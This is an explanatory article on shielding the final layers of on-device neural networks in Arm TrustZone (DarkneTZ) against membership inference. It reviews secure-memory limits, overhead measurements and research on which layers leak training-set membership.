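# Shielding the last layers of a neural network in TrustZone against membership inference

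## Models on devices, TrustZone and the two things an attacker may want

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a developer sets by training the network on example records. Developers have often kept their networks on servers, where users send data and get an answer back, but many now put them on the user's phone, camera or sensor instead. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) links this move to health care and finance rules that limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers, and to shorter delays and lighter network traffic. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on phones, notes that these apps also keep working without a connection.

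The drawback of running a network on a device is that somebody other than the developer controls the hardware. One response is to use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory and code the main operating system cannot read or change. TrustZone is the TEE of the chip designer Arm. Its protected memory is usually too small for a whole network, so Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, proposed running only the last few layers inside TrustZone. How much that helps depends on whether the attacker wants the network itself or facts about the people in the training data.

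### From an input to a confidence score

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It consists of a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, its activation. For a photograph, the first list holds the brightness values of the pixels. In the notation of Mo and colleagues, layer *l* computes

aˡ = f(Wˡaˡ⁻¹ + bˡ)

Layer l multiplies the previous layer's activation by the weights Wˡ, adds a set of constants bˡ (the biases), and passes each result through a simple non-linear function f. A common choice of f replaces every negative number with zero.

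The last layer, meaning the final one with weights, takes in features, which are numbers the earlier layers compute to describe the input. It outputs one raw score, or logit, per class. With *d* features and *q* classes, it has *d* × *q* weights and *q* biases, so its size grows with the number of classes.

A small example comes from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. A classifier for cats, chickens and dogs receives a photograph and produces the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. A function called softmax then turns these into confidence scores, positive numbers that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, which gives 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and divides each result by their sum, about 13.1. The confidence scores are 21% for cat, 69% for chicken and 10% for dog. Softmax has no weights and never changes the ranking of the classes,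 so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

Softmax also hides very little about the logits. The natural logarithm of the ratio between two confidence scores equals the difference between their logits. Chicken's logit is 2.2 and cat's is 1.0, so chicken is *e* to the power 1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable as cat. Someone with the exact scores can therefore recover all three logits except for a constant added to each, which doesn't change the scores.

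Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence score for the correct class. The loss is about 0.37 if the photograph shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog.

The gradient lists the slope of this loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The slope with respect to each logit is the confidence score for that class minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the chicken, these slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. Training moves each weight a small step against its slope, which here pushes the chicken's logit up and the other two down. Computing the slopes for an early layer requires working backwards from the loss through every later layer, using those layers' weights.

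Training can leave a trace in the loss that matters to an attacker, because it lowers the loss on the training records in particular. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the loss can keep falling after the classifier already gets a record right, as the scores move towards 0 and 100%. A network may therefore give a more confident answer for a photograph from its training set than for a similar photograph from elsewhere.

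### What an attacker on the device can read

*Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that a phone's owner can change its software. Whoever controls the operating system can use it to copy a network and pass it on. The network's file can be easy to find. Huang and colleagues describe tools that unpack an app and search it for the file extensions of common model formats, such as .tflite. Encrypting the file helps only until the app runs, because the app normally has to decrypt the network in memory before using it, and other tools copy it from there. Custom encryption and unusual formats make extracting the network much harder.

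The attacker only needs to install the app on their own phone to do this. Mo and colleagues also count malicious apps and a compromised operating system as attackers, and assume that the attacker has full access to everything outside the TEE.

An attacker with white-box access can run any input through the network, read the activations of every layer and, for a record whose correct class they know, compute the loss and the gradient. Two weaker kinds of access also matter.

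| Access | What the attacker sees | For the chicken photograph |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | All weights and activations | Everything, including the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 |
| Black-box | Only the outputs, here the confidence scores | 21%, 69%, 10% |
| Label-only | Only the predicted class | "Chicken" |

An attacker who drops from white-box to black-box access loses the weights, the inner activations and the gradients, but can still easily calculate the loss from the confidence score if they know the correct class. To hide the loss as well, the model must return only the label. A single query then tells the attacker no more than whether that label is correct.

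### Two assets, two attacks

Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that examines a photograph of a user's skin, predicts whether it shows melanoma and refers the user to a dermatologist. Suppose a hospital trained the classifier on photographs of its own cancer patients, and an insurer wants to know whether the hospital used a photograph it has of a customer's skin. If the insurer finds that it did, it learns that the customer was a cancer patient there. This attack is called membership inference. The attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in a model's training set. The attack harms the person in the photograph, who may never have installed the app.

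A company may spend heavily on a classifier that recognises groceries at a shop's checkout. The training pictures show tins and boxes, so nobody's privacy is at stake, but a rival who copies the classifier can sell the same service without the expense. This harms the developer and is called model stealing, which means obtaining a model's weights or a copy that works about as well. VanNostrand and colleagues treat a network as intellectual property if it has a custom architecture or if the developer trained it on proprietary data.

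One network can carry both assets, since the hospital's classifier may also have been expensive to build. A thief with an exact copy of the weights has white-box access, which gives the most information for membership inference, but successful membership inference does not reveal the weights. A defence might therefore stop the insurer from inferring membership without stopping the rival from stealing the model, so testing it against one attack does not show whether it stops the other.

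In their review of 71 papers on networks that run on devices, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the defence papers concern the developer's intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. DarkneTZ is an unusual defence because it was tested against membership inference.

### TrustZone and OP-TEE

Arm introduced TrustZone in 2003, according to Mann's *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization* (2018). TrustZone divides a device into two worlds. The normal world contains the ordinary operating system, such as Android, and its apps. The secure world contains a much smaller set of programs with their own memory. A processor core can run either world, but only one at a time.

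The hardware enforces the separation. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) explains that every memory address belongs to either a secure or a non-secure address space, as if each address had one extra bit. Software in the normal world can only produce non-secure addresses, so even the operating system's kernel, which can usually read all of a phone's memory, cannot address secure memory. Software in the secure world can access both spaces.

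The normal operating system enters the secure world by executing a special instruction. This instruction passes control to a small program called the secure monitor, which saves the processor's state and then switches to the secure world.

The secure world needs an operating system too. VanNostrand and colleagues and Mo and colleagues both used OP-TEE (Open Portable TEE), which runs alongside Linux. According to the OP-TEE project, it began as a proprietary product of the chip maker ST-Ericsson and became open source in June 2014. The programs that run on it are called trusted applications. When a program in the normal world requests one, OP-TEE loads it into secure memory and checks its signature before running it.

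That program, the client application, exchanges data with the trusted application through a shared buffer. The buffer must be in non-secure memory, the only kind the normal world can access. An attacker who controls the normal world can therefore read any unencrypted data in the buffer. If a network runs partly in each world, this data includes the activation passed to the trusted application and the output it returns.

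TrustZone does not stop a compromised operating system from refusing to run a trusted application, because Linux decides when OP-TEE runs. Arm accepts this in such designs because the user loses a service but no secret leaks. The threat model of VanNostrand and colleagues also excludes attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer information from how long a computation takes.

### Why secure memory is small

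Memory on the processor chip is the hardest kind to tamper with, but it is expensive. Arm puts the typical amount for the secure world at a couple of hundred kilobytes. If the secure world needs more, a controller can reserve part of the device's main memory for it, which is cheaper but easier to attack for someone with physical access. Ordinary apps can't use the reserved memory. The OP-TEE version that VanNostrand and colleagues examined fixed the amount at build time and left about 7 MB for trusted applications. By their figures, MobileNet-v2, a network designed for phones, needs 630 MB to run.

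Mo and colleagues used the HiKey 960, a development board with hardware comparable to a phone's. It had 16 MiB of secure memory (a mebibyte, MiB, is slightly more than a megabyte), with 14 MiB for the trusted application and 2 MiB for OP-TEE itself. Another 2 MiB of ordinary memory served as the shared buffer.

These values are software defaults, not hardware limits. They come from a configuration file for the board by Linaro (2015), which took over OP-TEE that year. Firmware code for the same board, in a copy hosted by the libreCMC project, reserves 60 MB for OP-TEE by default. An example in OP-TEE's *Frequently Asked Questions* leaves 30 MB for trusted applications on a different platform. *Secure Memory Configuration*, a manual for Huawei's Kunpeng servers, gives a fixed 128 MB as an example for end-user devices in general.

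The file from Linaro also includes a warning that secure memory is weakly protected on these boards. The start-up code omits the step that would lock the protection setting, so the normal-world kernel may be able to undo it. The board is therefore reasonable for measuring speed and memory use, but a poor choice for keeping real secrets.

If a whole network fit in the secure world, an attacker on the device would have only black-box access, or label-only access if the trusted application returned only the predicted class. Shielding aims to limit the attacker to one of these two levels.

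With 14 MiB available, a developer often has to choose which layers to shield and leave the rest exposed in the normal world. The attacker can then read the weights and activations of the exposed layers, including the activation that enters the first shielded layer, but not the weights and inner activations of the shielded layers. If the device only runs the network and does not train it further, the attacker also cannot obtain the exact gradients of the exposed layers, because the backward computation has to pass through weights they cannot read. The attacker's access is therefore between black-box and white-box, and its extent depends on which layers the developer shields.

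## How DarkneTZ runs the last layers inside TrustZone

DarkneTZ is a program that runs one block of consecutive neural-network layers in the secure world and the rest in the normal world. Mo and colleagues published its code, and other researchers still use it. *MATEE* (2026), a proposal for hardening OP-TEE, includes DarkneTZ among its test programs. DarkneTZ builds on Darknet, a neural-network library written in C that fits into a small secure memory because it depends on few other libraries. Two settings specify the first and last layers of the shielded block, so a developer could just as easily shield the network's first or middle layers. The advice to shield the last ones is based on evidence about membership inference.

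### Threat model and delivery

Mo and colleagues treat everything outside the TEE as hostile, but assume that the developer trained the network somewhere safe, without leaks. The attacker can therefore target only the finished network on the device.

The developer encrypts the shielded layers before sending them to the device, and the trusted application decrypts them inside secure memory, so that they are not readable in the normal world. For storage on the device, Mo and colleagues used AES-GCM, a standard encryption method, with a 128-bit key. They left delivery out of their timings because it happens only once per model update.

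VanNostrand and colleagues recommend a separate key for each pair of device and model, so that one leaked key cannot decrypt every copy. They also call for remote attestation, which lets the developer confirm from afar that nobody has altered the trusted application. The published DarkneTZ code has encryption switched off because the team that wrote it considered it unnecessary for a simulation. Shipping that version unchanged would expose the shielded layers every time they entered or left the TEE.

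### One inference, step by step

The code notes include an example with LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its first two layers with weights are convolutional. They slide a small grid of weights across the image, using the same weights at every position. After each one, a pooling step shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The example shields the remaining three layers, which are fully connected and have a separate weight for every pair of input and output.

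| Part of LeNet | World | Numbers it puts out | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers with pooling | Normal | 294 | 1,362 |
| First fully connected layer | Secure | 120 | 35,400 |
| Second fully connected layer | Secure | 84 | 10,164 |
| Last layer | Secure | 10 logits | 850 |
| Softmax | Secure | 10 confidence scores | None |

An inference begins in the normal world, where the client application holds the image. It computes the exposed layers one after another, ending with layer *l*. In the example, the result is a list of 294 numbers. The client application writes this activation, aˡ, into the shared buffer and calls the trusted application. The processor switches to the secure world, and the trusted application copies the 294 numbers into secure memory. It then computes the first shielded layer:

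aˡ⁺¹ = f(Wˡ⁺¹aˡ + bˡ⁺¹)

The attacker can read aˡ but not Wˡ⁺¹, bˡ⁺¹ or the result. The trusted application runs the remaining layers, up to the last layer *L*, and applies the softmax. It then writes an answer into the shared buffer and returns control to the normal world.

Returning all ten confidence scores would give the attacker black-box access, so if the softmax runs in the TEE, DarkneTZ's published code returns only the predicted class. The screen shows 100% for that digit and 0% for the others, whatever the real scores were, which amounts to label-only access.

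Mo and colleagues also tested looser settings, but their description of them is inconsistent. The text lists the top class, the top five classes or all classes, each with confidence scores. The chart legend lists ranks instead of scores for the top five and for all classes, and a ranking hides much more than a full set of scores.

In the LeNet example, the secure world holds 97% of the weights and biases but does about 8% of the multiplications. This is because the convolutional layers have few weights but use each one hundreds of times per image, while a fully connected layer uses each weight once. If the developer shielded only the last layer, the trusted application would receive 84 features and hold 850 weights and biases, less than 2% of the total. The last layers can therefore hold nearly all of a network's weights or very few, depending on the network and on how many layers the developer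 shields.

DarkneTZ can only shield consecutive layers. Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues (2022) ran into this limit in *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* when they tried to stop two attacks on a five-layer LeNet at once. They needed to shield the fifth layer against membership inference and the second against an attack that reconstructs training images, so DarkneTZ had to shield layers two to five. Their system, GradSec, shielded only the second and fifth, which reduced the trusted part of the system by 30% and training time by about 8%.

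### Fine-tuning on the device

DarkneTZ can also fine-tune a trained network, which means training it further on new records. The normal world supplies the correct class, and the trusted application computes the loss and updates the shielded layers. The trusted application then sends back the slope of the loss with respect to each number in aˡ, which the normal world needs to update the exposed layers. An attacker who reads these slopes can compute the exact gradients of the exposed layers, which ordinary inference would not reveal. After fine-tuning, the trusted application encrypts the shielded layers and passes them to the normal world for storage.

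### What "hiding one layer" means

The best-known claim about DarkneTZ is that hiding a single layer is enough to defend against membership inference. *Privacy-preserving machine learning system at the edge* (Mo, 2022), a doctoral thesis that covers the system, repeats the claim in its abstract. But the original experiments seem to count layers in two ways.

Mo and colleagues ran their main tests on two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-7. Their AlexNet had five convolutional layers and their VGG-7 had seven, and each network ended in one fully connected layer. In the tests of speed and memory, they moved layers into TrustZone in steps, starting from the end of the network. Step 1 moved only the softmax and the loss calculation. Step 2 added the fully connected layer, which is the last layer with weights, and steps from the third onward added convolutional layers.

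Step 1 alone protects nothing during inference, because the last layer is still in the normal world, where the attacker can read its logits and calculate the confidence scores from them. To withhold the scores, the developer has to shield the last layer as well.

The privacy tests probably included the last layer at step 1. Their charts run from zero to five shielded layers for AlexNet, which has six layers with weights, and from zero to seven for VGG-7, which has eight. Both ranges fit a rule that counts only layers with weights and leaves at least one exposed. Mo and colleagues also describe step 1 in those charts as the "output layer". An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2019), numbered only the layers with weights, which supports this reading. The evidence is not conclusive because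 the DarkneTZ paper never states the counting rule for the privacy tests.

The privacy result and the low overhead may therefore come from different configurations. This makes little difference at inference for the two small networks, because the significant jumps in processor time came from adding convolutional layers, not from adding the fully connected layer at step 2.

### How much memory the last layer needs

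Each weight or bias normally takes four bytes. With 1,024 features and 1,000 classes, the last layer therefore needs

(1,024 × 1,000 + 1,000) × 4 bytes = 4,100,000 bytes, or about 3.9 MiB

This agrees with the 4 MiB that Mo and colleagues give for an output layer with 1,000 classes. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000 classes.

Such a layer fits into the 14 MiB available on the HiKey 960 with about 10 MiB to spare. ResNet-50's last layer takes 2,048 features as input, which doubles the memory needed to 7.8 MiB. That still fits, although the trusted application also needs room for its code and activations. By default, DarkneTZ reserves 10 MiB for data and 1 MiB for the stack. Mo and colleagues measured about 11 MiB in use, regardless of how many layers they shielded.

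Mo and colleagues also tried a Grapeboard, a small development board with 5 MiB of secure memory. A 4 MiB layer leaves 1 MiB for everything else, including the secure operating system, which took 2 MiB on the HiKey. They suggest compressing the network for such devices. Storing each weight in one byte instead of four would shrink the 1,000-class layer to about 1 MiB. A layer with the same features but only 100 classes needs 0.4 MiB at full precision.

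Small microcontrollers with TrustZone have far less memory than either board. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) puts their secure memory at tens of kilobytes. LeNet's 3.4-kilobyte last layer would fit there, but the 1,000-class layer would not, even after compression.

### What the shielding costs

Mo and colleagues measured processor time, memory and power on the HiKey 960 and compared each split with the same network running entirely in the normal world. They slowed the board's fast cores from 2,362 to 903 MHz to keep overheating from distorting the results, and repeated every measurement 20 times. AlexNet and VGG-7 classified small images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet Tiny, which has 200.

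| Shielded part | Extra processor time, inference | Extra processor time, training |
|---|---|---|
| "Last layer" only | About 3% | Negligible |
| As many layers as TrustZone could hold | Up to 10 times the baseline | About 10% |

Even with TrustZone full, it held only about half of each network: three of AlexNet's six layers with weights and four of VGG-7's eight.

The tenfold figure applies to a one-off inference, in which the device starts the trusted application, reserves secure memory and classifies a single image. For VGG-7 on CIFAR-100, time in the operating system and TrustZone rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. Mo and colleagues report that further inferences added no processor time as long as the trusted application kept running, and they advise loading it in advance. That works for an app that classifies a stream of camera images, but an app that someone opens once a month to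 check a mole would have to either repeat the start-up each time or keep the secure memory occupied.

The abstract and conclusion both omit the tenfold figure. The conclusion gives 10% as the overhead of filling the secure memory, which is true only of training. A reader who relies on either section would greatly underestimate the overhead of a one-off inference with several shielded layers.

Darknet computes layers without weights, such as pooling, directly on the preceding layer, so shielding a pooling layer during training also moves the convolutional layer before it into TrustZone. As a result, processor time jumped one step earlier during training than during inference. Power use fell during training as more layers moved into TrustZone. It rose during inference, by about 3% with only the last layer shielded.

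Mo and colleagues also tested inference with six larger networks trained on ImageNet, from Tiny Darknet at 4 MB to a version of Darknet-53 at 159 MB. Processor time, memory use and power each rose by less than 2%. But Mo and colleagues describe the shielded part as the softmax or pooling layer and the loss calculation. Taken literally, that excludes the 4 MiB or more of weights in a 1,000-class last layer, so these results don't show how much overhead shielding those weights would add.

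In the 2019 paper, Mo and colleagues tested a similar split on a cheaper computer, the Raspberry Pi 3 Model B. They fine-tuned a smaller VGG-7 with up to four of its weighted layers in TrustZone and reported less than 2% extra time. The board is slower than the HiKey, so the fixed work of entering and leaving TrustZone takes up a smaller share of the total. However, the Pi is unsuitable for protecting real secrets because, as VanNostrand and colleagues point out, it lacks the hardware controller that separates secure from ordinary memory.

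These percentages all describe networks that run only on the main processor. Many phones also have a graphics chip or a dedicated AI chip, and Mo and colleagues suggest running the exposed layers there. Those layers would then finish sooner, so the same delay in TrustZone would make up a larger share of the total time. Huang and colleagues list working with such chips as a current source of overhead in TEE defences, along with limited secure memory and coordination between the two worlds.

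### Swapping layers in and out

A developer who wants to shield more layers than fit in secure memory could load them in turn. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, a Northwestern University report, and found it very slow. They wrote their own program because DarkneTZ cannot swap layers while it runs. On a Raspberry Pi 3B, they trained a network of three fully connected layers on 3,000 images of handwritten digits for ten epochs.

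| Where the network ran | 100 images per update | 50 images per update |
|---|---|---|
| Normal world | 352 s | 366 s |
| Secure world, all three layers loaded | 400 s | 405 s |
| Secure world, two layers at a time | 8,410 s | 12,629 s |
| Secure world, one layer at a time | 5,972 s | 8,947 s |

Running the whole network in the secure world made training 11 to 13% slower. Swapping layers made training 15 to 31 times slower than keeping all three layers loaded. Because of a bug, the program moved layers unnecessarily, which explains why loading two layers at a time took longer than loading one. With 100 images per update and one layer loaded at a time, swapping cut average memory use from 2.7 to 1.7 MB but raised the peak from 3.3 to 4.5 MB, because each transfer needed a second copy of the layer.

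These figures are consistent with the 3% for DarkneTZ, which loads its shielded layers once and leaves them in place. Training is also the worst case for swapping. Inference only needs to read layers from storage, but during training the program must also write every changed layer back, and Liu and colleagues found writing much slower than reading.

For inference, VanNostrand and colleagues estimated the cost of swapping from two measurements on a Raspberry Pi 3. A switch between the worlds took 75.1 microseconds, and decrypting one block of data took 163.7 nanoseconds. They counted LeNet as 11 layers, each of which needs a switch into the secure world and another one out, and as 191,790 bytes to decrypt:

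11 × 2 × 75.1 µs + 191,790 × 163.7 ns ≈ 33 ms

Swapping would add about 3.6 milliseconds to LeNet's normal 8.23, or 44%, if a block holds 16 bytes, as it does in the common AES cipher. The sum gives a larger increase, about four times LeNet's normal time, because it counts the processing time of a whole block for every byte.

The same measurements help explain why a fixed split can add little overhead. DarkneTZ needs to switch into the secure world and back only once per inference. At 75.1 microseconds each, the two switches would add 0.15 milliseconds to LeNet's 8.23 milliseconds, just under 2%.

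### The argument in four premises

The case for shielding the last layers against membership inference depends on four claims:

1. An attacker with white-box access can infer membership more accurately than an attacker who sees only the outputs.
2. The information that gives membership away is concentrated in the last layers and the output.
3. An attacker who cannot see the last layers or the full output can do no better than guess.
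4. TrustZone can run the last layers at little cost but cannot hold the whole network.

If all four hold, a developer with little secure memory should use it for the last layers and the softmax, and restrict what the trusted application returns.

Without the first premise, restricting the output would be enough, and there would be no reason to hide any weights. The third premise is much stronger than the second, because even if most of the signal is in the last layers, the exposed layers and a restricted output could still carry some of it. Mo and colleagues base the third premise on their own attacks, whose precision fell to about 50% once they shielded the last layer. The measurements on the HiKey support the first half of the fourth premise for small networks, provided that the trusted application is already running. The second half explains why one would shield only part of a network.

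Some of the literature also treats the same split as protection for the model itself. The original wording encourages this reading. The DarkneTZ paper has "model privacy" in its subtitle, and Mo writes of "reliable model privacy" in the thesis abstract, although the attack tested in both cases was membership inference. *Amulet* (2025) discusses shielding deep layers as one way to protect a model on a device, and criticises it for leaving the other layers open to the attacker.

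VanNostrand and colleagues took this step even though they had noted that the early work of Mo and colleagues aimed to protect training data, whereas their own aimed to keep the model confidential. They proposed running the later layers in the secure world partly because those layers contain more information about the training data. That is a reason to expect protection against membership inference, but it doesn't show how hard the hidden weights would be to replace.

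The further claim about the effort of rebuilding a network needs separate evidence, because none of the four premises concerns it. If a developer shielded only LeNet's last layer, a thief could copy 98% of the network's weights and biases and would have to find substitutes for the other 850.

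## Which layers reveal membership in the training set

A developer who shields only the last layers assumes that these layers reveal more about the training records than the rest of the network does. Three comparisons can test this assumption, and each supports a different claim.

- Give the attacker one layer at a time. If the attack works best with the last layer, that layer leaks most.
- Add the last layer to all the others. If the attack improves, the last layer leaks something the others do not.
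- Take the last layer away and leave the attacker everything else. If the attack then does no better than guessing, the signal disappears when the developer hides that layer.

The only way to imitate shielding a layer is to test the attack without access to that layer. In an invented example, half the records are members, so guessing is right 50% of the time. An attack is right 75% of the time using only the last layer, 74% using only the layer before it, and 75% using both. The last layer leaks the most, but hiding it lowers the attack's accuracy by only one percentage point.

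### From a record to a membership score

Much of the evidence on layers comes from a white-box attack that Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, designed. The attacker has a record and its correct class, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the record through the network and keep every layer's activation, the confidence scores and the loss.
2. Work backwards from the loss to get the gradient for each layer's weights.
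3. Feed all of this, along with the correct class, into a second neural network, which has a separate branch for each kind of input.
4. Let the second network merge its branches into one number, the probability that the record was in the training set.

The second network has to learn what members look like, and in the main tests the attacker already knew many of them. For CIFAR-100, the attacker had 25,000 of the 50,000 training images and another 5,000 images from outside the training set. An insurer with one customer's photograph would not have such a collection. Nasr and colleagues also tried an attacker who had some of the training records but did not know which of their records were members. This attacker sorted the records into two groups and labeled the group with smaller gradients as members. It was right 75.0% of the time on AlexNet, almost the same as the better-informed attack.

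Gradients help reveal membership because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss until its average over the training set is close to zero. The gradients of individual records could still be large and cancel out, but a network with millions of weights can fit nearly every training record, and then each record's own gradient shrinks too. Training does not force the gradient to shrink on records outside the training set.

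The last layer shows this most simply. For one record, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight that links feature *j* to class *i* is

(pᵢ − yᵢ) × aⱼ

Here pᵢ − yᵢ is the confidence score for class *i* minus the correct answer, and aⱼ is the feature. For the chicken photograph, the difference was −0.31. If the feature is 2 (an invented value), the slope is −0.62. If training on that photograph had raised the score from 69% to 99%, the slope would be only −0.02.

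Backpropagation starts from the same differences pᵢ − yᵢ and multiplies them by weights and activations on its way to the first layer. When the differences are close to zero, the gradients tend to be small in every layer, so different layers reveal much of the same information about membership through their gradients.

The formula, which Ait Messaoud and colleagues also give in their analysis of how gradients leak, contains no weights. An attacker who reads the features entering a shielded last layer and receives all the confidence scores can therefore calculate that layer's gradient without seeing its weights. Returning only the predicted class prevents this.

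A network reveals more about membership late in training. Nasr and colleagues tested this in federated learning, where several parties train one network together and a server collects their updates. An attack run from the server classified membership correctly 57.4% of the time when it used AlexNet's updates from five points in the first 25 rounds of training, and 85.1% of the time when it used five points between rounds 100 and 300.

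### How little separates the layers

To compare layers, Nasr and colleagues attacked an AlexNet that someone else had trained on CIFAR-100. The network had five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

| Layer the attack used | Accuracy from activations | Accuracy from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Second to last | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Third to last | 72.9% | 73.5% |
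| Fourth to last | – | 72.6% |
| All of the above together | 74.6% | 75.15% |

The last layer leaks most, but the differences between adjacent layers are very small. Attacking the last layer is half a point more accurate than attacking the one before it, and with 10,000 test records, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Comparing attacks on the same records can make such a difference more reliable than this suggests. The attack using the fourth-to-last layer's gradient was still 22.6 points more accurate than guessing, which is 90% of the margin achieved with the last layer's gradient.

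Combining layers barely helped either. The best combination, all gradients and all activations, gave an attack accuracy of 75.18%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the output already contains the membership information in the earlier activations. The earlier activations also contain most of what is in the output, which helps the attacker.

The 74.1% is the most troubling figure for DarkneTZ because the second-to-last activation in this AlexNet is the list of features that would pass through the shared buffer if a developer shielded only the last layer. By these figures, the attacker would lose half a point, although DarkneTZ's own attack tests gave very different results. The attacker could not get the exact gradients of the earlier layers as long as the device only runs the network.

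This AlexNet was also an easy target because it classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 44% of new ones. Results for other networks show where white-box access makes a difference.

| Network and data | Confidence scores only | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
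| Fully connected, hospital records | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Fully connected, shopping records | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Adding the inner activations to the confidence scores barely improved the attack, while adding gradients improved it by 0.9 to 6.6 points. For DenseNet, the best-known case, Nasr and colleagues report 54.5% for a black-box attack and 74.3% for the white-box one in their introduction, a gap of nearly 20 points. Their results table lists 67.7% for the black-box attack on the same network, which reduces the gap to 6.6 points. The smaller gap fits the other networks better and is still large enough to support the premise that white-box access helps.

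It doesn't show which layers to hide, though. The layer-by-layer figures come from AlexNet, where gradients helped the attack least. DenseNet had 25.62 million weights, compared with 1.7 million in the ResNet, and the extra signal in its gradients could be spread quite differently across its layers.

### A measure of exposure for each layer

In the 2019 paper that preceded DarkneTZ, Mo and colleagues compared layers without running an attack. They split a set of training images into two halves, S and T, and trained a VGG-7 on S alone. For each layer, they then made two copies of the network and froze all the other layers. They trained one copy further on S and the other on S and T together.

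For each copy they took the average loss on T minus the average loss on S. The result is ε_s for the copy that trained only on S, and ε_b for the copy that trained on both halves. The exposure of the layer is

R = (ε_s − ε_b) / ε_s

The first term, ε_s, is the gap between unseen and seen images after the layer has trained on S as fully as possible. The second, ε_b, is the gap that remains after the layer has also trained on T. R is therefore the share of the gap that depends on which images this layer trained on.

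In an example with invented losses, the network has a loss of 0.90 on T and 0.10 on S after a late layer is trained further on S, so ε_s is 0.80. After the layer is trained further on both halves, the losses are 0.50 and 0.18, so ε_b is 0.32. R is then (0.80 − 0.32) / 0.80 = 0.6. An early layer might have an ε_s of 0.60 and an ε_b of 0.54, which gives an R of only 0.1.

Mo and colleagues found the lowest exposure in the first layer and higher values in later layers. Exposure peaked in the last convolutional layer on all three datasets, at 0.63 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). It was lower in the fully connected layer that follows, and much lower per neuron (per number the layer outputs). They conclude that exposure grows the closer a layer is to the output, but their results don't fit this pattern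 at the very end of the network.

A developer who followed R would therefore start with the last convolutional layer. This is less convenient, because adding convolutional layers raised DarkneTZ's processor time.

R also doesn't measure risk directly, because it's a ratio and a layer can score highly even if the gap is tiny. The gap was smallest on MNIST, where the network classified 99.29% of images correctly, and largest on CIFAR-10, yet R peaked higher on MNIST. The test changes one layer at a time, so it can support the claim that a layer leaks most, but it can't show what an attacker would still find in the other layers.

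### Do the weights reveal more than the loss?

Gradients improved the attack of Nasr and colleagues, but a better black-box attack might have caught up. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that it would, under one assumption about training. Training is partly random, so the same records can produce many different sets of weights θ. They assumed that the probability of each set depends only on the total loss on the training records:

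P(θ) ∝ exp(−(1/T) × total training loss)

The constant T sets how random training is. On this assumption, a record *z* affects the weights only through its own loss. When the attacker compares the case in which *z* was in the training set with the case in which it wasn't, the losses on the other records cancel out. The evidence for membership that remains is

(τ(z) − loss on z) / T

where τ(z) is roughly the loss that networks typically have on *z* if they never trained on it. For example, suppose a network has a loss of 0.1 on a blurred photograph, and similar networks typically have 1.5. The photograph was probably in the training set. If similar networks also have 0.1, because the photograph is an easy one, the loss reveals nothing. (These losses are invented.) The weights matter only because they determine the loss, so an attacker who knows the loss and can estimate τ gains nothing from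 reading them.

If this theorem applied to ordinary networks, a white-box attack would do no better than a good black-box attack. Exposing the last layer still wouldn't be safe, because an attacker who can read the whole network can calculate the loss.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, argue that the assumption fails for the way developers train most networks. The formula for P(θ) holds for a procedure that adds carefully designed noise and shrinks its steps toward zero. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, computes each step from a small random batch of records, and its steps do not shrink to zero.

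Suri and colleagues derived a different optimal score for this method. It includes the loss, the record's gradient and the Hessian, a table of how each slope changes as the weights change. The attacker uses the gradient and the Hessian to calculate how strongly the record pulls on the weights and how closely its pull lines up with that of the other training records. Both calculations require the weights. The derivation assumes, among other things, that removing one record leaves the loss at the end of training and the Hessian unchanged.

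They tested the resulting white-box attack against LiRA, a strong black-box attack that uses reference networks trained with and without the record. They scored both by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On shopping records, the white-box attack scored 0.703, LiRA 0.644 and the loss alone 0.531. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the white-box attack caught 13.7% of members and LiRA 4.7%. The white-box attack had no clear advantage on images. It scored 0.594 against 0.578 on pictures of clothes, a difference within the margin of error, and 0.542 against 0.568 on handwritten digits.

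Few real attackers could use this method. The networks were tiny, with 32 hidden neurons for the shopping records and six for the clothes, and the attacker had to know every other record in the training set. The attack became much weaker without that knowledge, and Suri and colleagues recommend using the attack for auditing. The knowledge alone does not explain the attack's success, since a black-box attack with the same information scored 0.737 on a smaller set of shopping records, while the white-box attack scored 0.791.

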